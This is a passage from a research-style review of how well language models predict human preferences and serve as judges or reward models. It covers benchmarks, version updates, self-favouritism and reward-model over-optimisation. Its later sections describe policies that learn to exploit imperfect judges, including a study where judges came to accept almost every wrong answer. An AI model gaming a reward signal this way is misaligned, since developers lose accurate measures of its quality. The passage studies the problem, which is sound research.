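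Size can also change which preferences a model predicts. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters where various travellers would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. The two larger models chose the same favourite destination for only 30% of traveller profiles, and their top five destinations overlapped by 12% on average. The study has no data on real travellers, so it can't show which model was right, but two models that disagree this much can't both be close to what people do.

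### Predicting one person

Models predict individuals less well than groups, and a short description of the person doesn't help much. In the study by Proma and colleagues, the best model's initial ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating. They contrast this with earlier research in which models were given long interviews with about 1,000 people. Those models reproduced people's answers almost as well as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that information about the person matters a great deal.

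A person's past behaviour is one source of such information. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The records contain about two million actions, including watching, liking, searching, buying and complaining to customer service. The models had to predict what a user did next, such as whether they liked a video, how long they watched it, or what they wrote to a seller.

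Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored highest of the models, with 44.6 out of 100. Three human annotators averaged 56.1 on a sample of the tasks, so the records contained useful clues that the models missed. A different Claude model graded the written replies, which could have favoured Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 also leads on the average of the other measures.

To test whether the history itself mattered, Chen and colleagues removed it or replaced it with another user's. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an action that happened than to one that didn't, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-235B scored 67% with the user's own history, 52% with none and 49% with someone else's. A model therefore needs information about the individual to beat chance by much.

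For users with very long records, however, extending the text from 32,000 tokens to as many as 128,000 did not consistently improve predictions. Searching the history for relevant episodes or summarising it helped only a little. The annotators could search the records too, and many of their mistakes came from failing to find or combine scattered evidence. Some of the gap may close as models get better at using long documents, which is a different skill from knowing what people generally like.

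The simulated users also resembled one another too much. Real users differed from each other far more than each varied from one occasion to the next. The ratio of variation within users to variation between them was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for the models' predictions. The models also predicted far too many likes and purchases, and wrote more polite complaints than real customers do. A company that used them to estimate how many customers were about to leave would probably get too low a number.

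### Preferences that change

The slow progress on Americans' Changing Lives suggests that scale helps less with predicting how a person will change. Language models have also been tested on predicting change across whole populations. In a retrospective test on 16 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, they predicted the change from 2010 to 2024 with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for a naive forecast, and got the direction right for 94% of the questions. However, models released in the 2020s were trained on a lot of text written after 2010, so some of this accuracy may come from information in their training data about how opinion changed.

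They did badly when a trend reversed. The share of Americans who accept same-sex relations rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted 69% for 2024. Assuming no change since 2021 would have given an error of 7 points, half of GPT-4o's 14. The survey had also changed how it collected answers, so part of the fall may not reflect a real change in opinion.

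A larger model trained on the same text would have learned from the same five decades of rising acceptance. It might have reproduced that trend more accurately and still missed the reversal, unless the text contained early signs of it.

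## Have successive released models improved?

Chatbots released since 2024 have become much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but only slightly better at picking the answers people prefer. The best evidence comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 general language models as judges, all with the same prompt, in March and April 2026. The test included more than one generation of models from several developers, so successive models from the same developer can be compared.

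### Three generations on the same tests

The judges took three tests. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts and is the only one of the three that mainly measures preference. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, each pair containing one right and one wrong answer to the same hard question. *RewardBench* (2024) mixes chat, safety and reasoning.

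| Model (release) | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 83.0% | 75.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 80.9% | 67.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 83.1% | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 78.8% | 69.6% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 82.9% | 83.8% | 93.2% |
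| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 84.3% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 85.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

OpenAI's main models gained 14.5 points on JudgeBench in under two years but 0.4 points on MT-Bench, where the standard error of a single score is about 0.8. The Google and Anthropic models gained 10 to 13 points on JudgeBench and 2 points or less on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they varied size alone.

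The table also allows a small test of predictability. Extending a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gives a forecast of 83.5% for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, close to the actual 81.2%. The same method gives 80.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 69.6%. On MT-Bench it gives 85.3% for the small model, which scored 78.8%, below both of its predecessors. The method's success with the larger models was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for the smaller ones.

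GPT-5.4-mini may be better than its scores here show. To keep conditions similar for all the judges, Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that some newer models, including both GPT-5.4 models, do before answering. The older OpenAI models in the table don't have this kind of reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini might have matched its predecessor.

Norman and colleagues attribute the narrow range of MT-Bench scores to a ceiling effect, which is plausible. But the test also dates from 2023, so it couldn't detect any improvement newer judges may have made in comparing the longer and better answers that chatbots write now.

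Position bias got worse in all three lines of larger models. It is measured by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first is from one half. It rose from 4.5 to 8.3 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, from 0.2 to 3.8 between the two Gemini models, and from 0.8 to 1.5 between the two Claude models. In the mini line it fell to 1.3, although the newer model agreed with people less often.

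No comparable series seems to exist for two other commonly used tests, PPE and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.4% and the later Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, but Opus is a larger and more expensive model, so the two aren't successive versions of the same product. The test also deliberately avoids matters of taste, so even a full series of scores would provide little evidence of progress on them.

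### A newer model or a larger one?

Specialised preference models make it easier to separate the effect of size from that of a newer training recipe. Liu and colleagues compared their Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which all learned from the same data, with older preference models on seven tests. The table compares their four Qwen3 models with the best older model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Preference model | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Human | JudgeBench | Average of seven tests |
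|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B (older) | 76.5% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 61.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 70.9% |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 68.3% | 67.6% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 75.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 77.8% |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 78.2% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 79.3% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average score than a model 41 times its size. It scores higher on five of the seven tests and lower on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, by 5 and 8 points. Among the new models, each doubling of size raised the average by about 2.9 points at the small end and 1.5 at the large end. On JudgeBench, however, the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1.7-billion one.

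Most of the advantage over the older models probably comes from the training data. Liu and colleagues observe that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or used very similar training data, and conclude that open preference models had made little progress since September 2024. Three of their own models provide more direct evidence, because all three build on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The first scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2, the second 71.8% and the V2 model 84.1%. Since the base model stayed the same, the 12-point jump must come from the new data and training.

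A newer underlying model didn't help in the closest available comparison. With the V2 data, the 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, which is newer than Llama 3.1, scored 78.4% in Malik and colleagues' test, almost 6 points below the Llama version. The result shows that a newer model isn't always a better starting point, but it is weak evidence of how a newer Llama would have scored, because Qwen and Llama come from different developers.

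Malik and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on how the starting point matters. They trained preference models on the same data from different versions of Llama 3.1 and compared the best result from each:

- Starting from the 8-billion-parameter base model gave 64.9% on RewardBench 2.
- Starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same model gave 72.8%.
- Starting from the instruction-tuned version with 70 billion parameters gave 76.1%.

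Post-training therefore added 7.9 points, while having almost nine times as many parameters added only 3.3. Not all post-training improved every skill. In Tülu 3, another model built on Llama 3.1, the training stages after supervised tuning raised the preference model's average from 68.2% to 68.7% but lowered its safety score from 89.8% to 86.4%.

The benefit of a new recipe can also depend on model size. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter judge beat the corresponding older version by 16.4% on average, while the 32-billion-parameter judge gained only 1.7%. A forecast based on the smaller judge's gain would have been far too high for the larger one.

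### Successors that judge worse

The best-known claim that a model got worse after an update comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved a lot over the same months. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step. A different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the result is better evidence of changed behaviour than of a lost ability, though the change still mattered to anyone who kept using the old prompt.

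Newer studies find similar reversals in judging. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had successive models mark essays and measured their agreement with human scores by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the 90% confidence interval for the change at each step:

| Update | Change in agreement with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
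| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Two updates improved the model's agreement with human markers, two reduced it and one was inconclusive. After both Sonnet updates, the newest model agreed with them less than Sonnet 4 did, although it did slightly better on MT-Bench. All five updates changed how strictly the model marked. These results contradict the study's prediction, made before the data were seen, that strictness would change while agreement stayed the same.

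*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used the same prompt to compare how well older and newer versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Newer versions weren't consistently better, and some got items wrong that their predecessors had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of such errors on tests that included programming problems, and found none that worked everywhere.

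An update can also make a judge nearly useless for a particular job, such as choosing the best proposals, without making its scores wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.1 and its successor 3.2 scored the same research proposals. The new version gave 93% of them one identical score, and switching to it replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Random selection would have replaced 70% on average.

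Judges are much more stable when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5.5, graded 1,540 answers to puzzles and agreed on 96.4%. The paper's conclusion that judge quality has levelled off at Opus 4.8 goes too far, because two judges can agree and both be wrong, and checking an answer against a solution is far easier than predicting what someone will like.

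Developers who train their own judges can limit the losses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained judges on answers from newer models and tested them on answers from older ones. These judges did slightly worse than judges trained on the older answers when both had ordinary supervised training, but could do better when trained with a method that learns from pairs of good and bad outputs.

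### Does preference judgement follow general capability?

If preference judgement rose with general capability, a forecaster could predict it from the many existing forecasts of capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with training compute. A developer could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

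Newer results on judging are mixed. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between how well eight Llama and Qwen models solved mathematics problems and how well they judged solutions to them. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97, and judging a proof has little to do with taste. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) examined whether judges with higher scores on general benchmarks agreed more with people about safety. Scores on knowledge tests had average correlations with this agreement of 0.62 and 0.68 on two of its datasets, but there were many exceptions, and no ability consistently predicted how well models judged.

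The 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues provide another check, with JudgeBench as a rough measure of reasoning ability. Their JudgeBench and MT-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.69, but a judge that scores 10 points higher on JudgeBench scores only about 1 point higher on MT-Bench, on average. Without the four judges with the lowest MT-Bench scores, the correlation falls to 0.47.

A few very weak models can make correlations between benchmarks look stronger than they are. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes across 17 preference models. Three of the 17 did very badly, and the researchers had deliberately trained some models on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is only about 0.46. The tests can reliably separate a broken model from a working one, but they are little help in predicting which of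 two good models will agree with people more often.

### What makes the comparisons unreliable

Scores from different studies are often not comparable, even for the same model and test. Liu and colleagues reported a JudgeBench score of 59.8% for GPT-4o, while Norman and colleagues reported 66.7%. The 7-point difference is almost as large as the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Different scoring rules may be one reason. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors, whereas Norman and colleagues measured agreement from a single verdict per pair.

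The problem is worse for RewardBench 2. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79% for GPT-4o-mini on the items it covered, while Liu and colleagues list the larger GPT-4o at 64.9%. The smaller model is unlikely to be 14 points better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops one of the test's six parts, sets aside 500 items for developing its method and averages three runs, so its scores aren't comparable with those in either of the other papers.

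The prompt can also change which model is the better judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 82.3% with a longer prompt, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 94.8% to 98.0%. If a developer wrote its prompt for the old model, testing both the old model and its successor with that prompt may put the successor at a disadvantage.

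Scores on public tests also rise for reasons unrelated to skill at judging. JudgeBench builds on public questions with known answers, and models released in 2026 may have learned some of them in training. Malik and colleagues built a test mostly from unpublished prompts, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new prompts were also harder, so memorisation can't explain the whole gap. But scores on the two tests were less closely related among other developers' models than among the researchers' own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

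A test can show little further progress once most models score highly on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page lists that test as saturated, and Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% often brought no improvement elsewhere. JudgeBench may be the next to saturate, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got only about a dozen of its 350 pairs wrong. JudgeBench is also probably harder for GPT-4o than for other models, because it was built from GPT-4o's own answers to questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. This may partly explain the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

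Language models helped to label some of these tests, and this can favour judges from the same family. In RewardBench 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked which answers were factually accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, especially when they come from a model by the same provider. A new Claude model could therefore score higher because it shares an older Claude model's errors.

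This favouritism matters more when the judge has more freedom. On one part of *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots offer useful help beyond what the user asked for, GPT-5.5 led the next-best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), where judges had reference answers and detailed marking instructions, Claude Opus 5 favoured another Claude model by only 1.1 points, marked itself down slightly, and ranked the models in the same order as judges from two other companies. *Puzzling-Bench* found that the extra marks Opus 4.8 gave its own family fell from 1.4 points to 0.3 when the reference answers became more complete. Questions of taste have no reference answer, so favouritism is likely to be largest on tests meant to measure preferences.

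## Does accuracy hold up when a model is trained against the predictor?

The tests described so far measure a predictor's accuracy on answers collected beforehand. During training, the predictor instead scores new answers from a policy, which learns to produce answers that score highly. Some of those answers are good, but the predictor overrates others. As the policy learns to produce more overrated answers, a fixed test becomes a worse guide to how accurate the predictor is during training.

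Selection alone causes part of the problem. Suppose a preference model's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and its errors average zero. But if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, that answer will score about 4.6 points above the average, and only 2.3 of those points will come from quality. The rest will be error, because an answer with a large error in its favour is more likely to get the highest score.

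In this example, quality still rises as selection gets stricter, but only half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. This can happen when training leads the policy to write answers unlike any the preference model learned from.

### The gold score rises, then falls

The standard account of over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Paying people to rate answers throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large preference model, the "gold" model, instead. The gold model labelled comparisons, and smaller "proxy" models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

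They measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a policy now gives only answers that used to make up a thousandth of its output, in the same proportions as before, each of those answers is 1,000 times more likely, and the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The distance d in their formulas is the square root of the divergence.

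They tested two ways of optimising. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which corresponds to a divergence of about ln N − (N − 1)/N. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both vary by method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero at a distance of 5.

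The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a forecaster could use smaller proxies to predict over-optimisation with a larger one. For example, if the larger proxy raised α by 10% and lowered β by 10%, the peak gain in best-of-N would rise by 34%. But this requires the same starting policy, the same gold model and proxies that differ only in size, and a new generation usually changes more than size.

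### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The derivation treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so finding a slightly better answer takes many more draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this idealised setting, contain no information about any others, so the best answer they can identify is no better than the best of 2M draws. The limit on divergence works similarly, since a policy with a divergence of K can do about as well as picking the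 best of e^K answers. More data doesn't help if the policy can't move far enough to exploit it, and moving further without enough data to identify good answers doesn't help either and may do harm.

If K is large enough not to matter and we ignore constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by about 25%. The natural logarithm of the number of comparisons rises from 8.0 to 12.6, and √(12.6/8.0) is about 1.25. A further 25% would take around 420 million comparisons.

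The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers drew 600 answers from a small chatbot for each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and had the gold model label up to 300,000 pairs. They then found the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts by choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The table shows how well four functions of M, each with two fitted constants, matched the results for the smallest proxy. To create noisy labels, the researchers made the gold model's choices partly random, which reversed a third of them.

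| Gain grows with | Fit with exact labels (R²) | Fit with noisy labels (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Returns diminish sharply, but it's unclear from the data whether this proxy follows √(log M) or log M. For the larger proxies, which were trained on exact labels, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. The choice of curve affects long forecasts. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) predicts that going from 300,000 to 30 million will add 59% of the gain made between the first two points, while log M predicts 74%.

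The formula is more useful for describing the shape of the curve than for predicting where it will flatten, because that prediction also depends on the formula's constants. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 8.0, so the formula without its constants implies that divergence became the tighter limit at about 3,000 comparisons. But the measured gain kept growing up to 300,000. The full theory has an extra term for the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, which would raise that number, but nobody knows the term's value for real prompts.

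The theory also differs from real preference models, which are useful because they generalise to answers they have never seen. In the theory, comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. The good fit on new prompts suggests that the formula holds despite this difference, at least for this gold model. The researchers chose or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy rather than training one, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

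### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Developers who choose between two judges usually pick the one with the higher accuracy on a fixed test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* examined whether the more accurate judge also trains the better policy in creative writing, where no program can check an answer. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges then learned from the gold judge's verdicts. "Answer-only" judges learned to name the better story directly, while "thinking" judges used reinforcement learning to learn to reason first.

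The policy wrote two stories for each training prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. The policy's stories changed as it learned, so the judge had to compare stories that were not in its own training data.

Thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the gold judge rated the policies trained with answer-only judges higher in seven of eight matched settings. The lead at the policies' best points averaged 126 Elo, so the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 67% of the time. In five of the eight settings, the lead was clearly larger than chance would explain.

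Accuracy did not reliably predict which judge would train the better policy, even between two stages of the same judge's training. One thinking judge with 4 billion parameters improved from 79.2% to 82.3% on the fixed test, but the earlier version trained the better policy. In another comparison, a trained thinking judge with 83.2% accuracy initially produced a much better policy than an untrained one with 60.0%, reaching a rating of 803. The more accurate judge was the better choice if training stopped at that peak, but by step 460 its policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the untrained judge.

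Increasing the judge's size was more dependable. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge in the study was the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, so extra size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. A line fitted to the results gives a gain of 136 Elo points per doubling in size for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. The fit uses only 16 runs, and among thinking judges the 8-billion-parameter version slightly beat the 14-billion one.

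The main result depends heavily on the gold judge, which was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges and may simply have favoured the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, and it chose those from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to a coin flip. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point opened with the same line, so a high gold rating doesn't guarantee that readers would enjoy a collection of them. The study shows that higher test accuracy doesn't always bring more success in training, but it can't establish which kind of judge is better for human readers.

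### Why ranking answers correctly isn't enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a preference model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy poorly. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of answers the policy is likely to give. Suppose the policy's usual answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while answers it almost never gives have scores from 0 to 1. Even if the ranking is perfect, the policy learns very slowly because its usual answers all get almost the same score.

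They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy. Their theorem gives a minimum training time proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the minimum. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance without improving the preference model, so in the experiments they first put every model's scores on the same scale.

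In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy learned from several preference models. Some had been trained on the policy's own answers, some on a public dataset called UltraFeedback, and some on a mixture. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the true scores in place of human ratings. The researchers made another preference model by compressing these scores while keeping their order.

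| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The model with the perfect ranking raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across six preference models, the gain after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The second correlation is negative partly because the six included a model built to be accurate but slow. Even so, Razin and colleagues found in several experiments that models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.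 Choosing models by their accuracy on a fixed set of UltraFeedback answers would have favoured them.

Accuracy matters more the longer training goes on. With less accurate preference models, the true score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In best-of-N, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice because the method uses only the ranking. The results on slow learning therefore apply to reinforcement learning with a limited budget, which is how developers often use preference models.

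Accuracy is also a weak guide because some errors do no harm, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). An error about an answer that the policy almost never gives hardly affects training, and scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre but more likely answer is worth 0.8, and the rest are worth −1. The policy settles on the mediocre answer for a long time when the scores are correct, but goes straight to the best one when the mediocre answer is scored −1.

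They then trained each of four policies with 13 preference models and compared the preference models' accuracy with the true gain, again using ArmoRM as the truth. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Leaving out errors that were unlikely to matter usually improved the correlation, but it still didn't exceed 0.4. Nobody seems to have a test yet that reliably identifies the best preference model to train with, short of training a policy.

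These results also mean that a developer can't assume a preference model that worked well for training one generation will work well for the next. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with the same four public preference models and found that the best preference model to train with depended on the policy. A preference model may give widely different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to its successor's. It would then be less useful for training, even though its accuracy on the old test would be unchanged.

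### Calibration can survive training

A judge's probabilities can also hold up better than these results might suggest. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked a judge's calibration throughout the training of a policy. The judge has about 26 billion parameters and gives the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the right answer. They calibrated it once, on about 1,000 answers from four other models, and then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps.

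On the 25,600 answers that the policy gave during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 7.4 percentage points on average, versus 14.1 points for a comparison judge built on the same language model. The main judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of growing overconfidence. The policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard mathematics test. A policy trained with the correct answers scored 76.9%, and one trained with random rewards scored 72.8%.

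Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The comparison judge's policy reached 75.5%, and with only one training run per judge, the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. The lack of a clear gain is partly explained by the training method. The policy learned by comparing eight answers to the same problem, and a more accurate judge can add little when all eight are right or all are wrong, as they were in 57% of cases.

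The judge's calibration got worse in a second run, which used only problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the researchers suggest recalibrating it on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. The result suggests that a forecaster should recheck a judge's probabilities whenever the mix of questions changes, even if the judge stays the same.

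This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable case. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, training was short, and the researchers' employer built the judge. The task was also mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. A calibrated forecast of preferences would have to match how people's preferences are split, and standard preference models do this badly even before anyone trains a policy against them.

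### Does the predictor have to keep up with the policy?

An accuracy forecast based on a fixed test holds during training only if the preference model improves relative to the policy it scores. If the new policy's answers are harder to compare, a new preference model can be as accurate as forecast on old answers and still make more mistakes than its predecessor did.

It is less clear whether how soon training stops improving a policy depends on the gap in ability between the policy and its judge, or mostly on the quality of the judge. The creative-writing experiments give some evidence that the gap matters. With the same 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy's at around step 130. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a policy with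 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though they noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

To separate the two explanations, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, combined two small policies with different judges in 12 pairings. The task was school mathematics, so the study measures correctness, not preference. The judges saw no reference answers and didn't change during training. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps:

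| Judge | Right answers ranked above wrong ones before training | Answers accepted | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
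| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but the policy was never more accurate than at the start. The judges aren't the only reason it failed to improve, because this policy gained only about two points even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. But that difficulty improving doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far under the weaker judges. One judge ranked three quarters of pairs correctly at the start, but ended up accepting nearly every answer from a policy that was almost always wrong.

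The judge's initial accuracy predicted the damage better than the gap in ability did. Across the 12 pairings, Wang measured how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, as a share of the maximum possible rise. This had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial accuracy and only −0.30 with the gap. In one comparison planned in advance, the pairing with the larger gap in the judge's favour went wrong after about 26 steps, while the other, which had a more accurate judge, lasted about 90. With only 12 pairings, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

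Wang also used a line fitted to the first eight pairings to forecast the rise for three new judges from their initial accuracy, a kind of test that is rare in this field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast was off by less than 0.02 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and by 0.16 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. It ranked all three correctly, which would happen by chance one time in six. Size alone would have been a poor predictor, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

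If Wang's result holds more widely, the judge's accuracy on the policy's answers should matter more to a developer than which model is larger or more capable. The developer would still need to improve the judge as the policy improves, because the judge's accuracy can fall as the policy's answers get better. The study also provides little evidence about policies that are stronger than their judges, because the judge was smaller than the policy in only one of the 12 pairings, and that judge could solve almost as many of the problems as the policy.

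## What happens when people cannot judge the answers?

Tests of preference judgement usually treat people's choices as correct. This is reasonable when people can easily see which answer is better, but few people can compare two long proofs or programs in a few minutes. As later models write more answers of this kind, people's choices will contain more mistakes. A choice is a mistake, rather than a matter of taste, if the person would change it after noticing what they had missed.

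Suppose annotators choose the better answer in 90% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. A model that always knew the better answer would agree with their labels 90% of the time on the easy pairs and 60% on the hard ones, although it made no mistakes on either. The formula for noisy labels used earlier, e + (1 − 2e)a, gives the scores of weaker models, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the annotators':

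| Model's true accuracy | Score on easy pairs | Score on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

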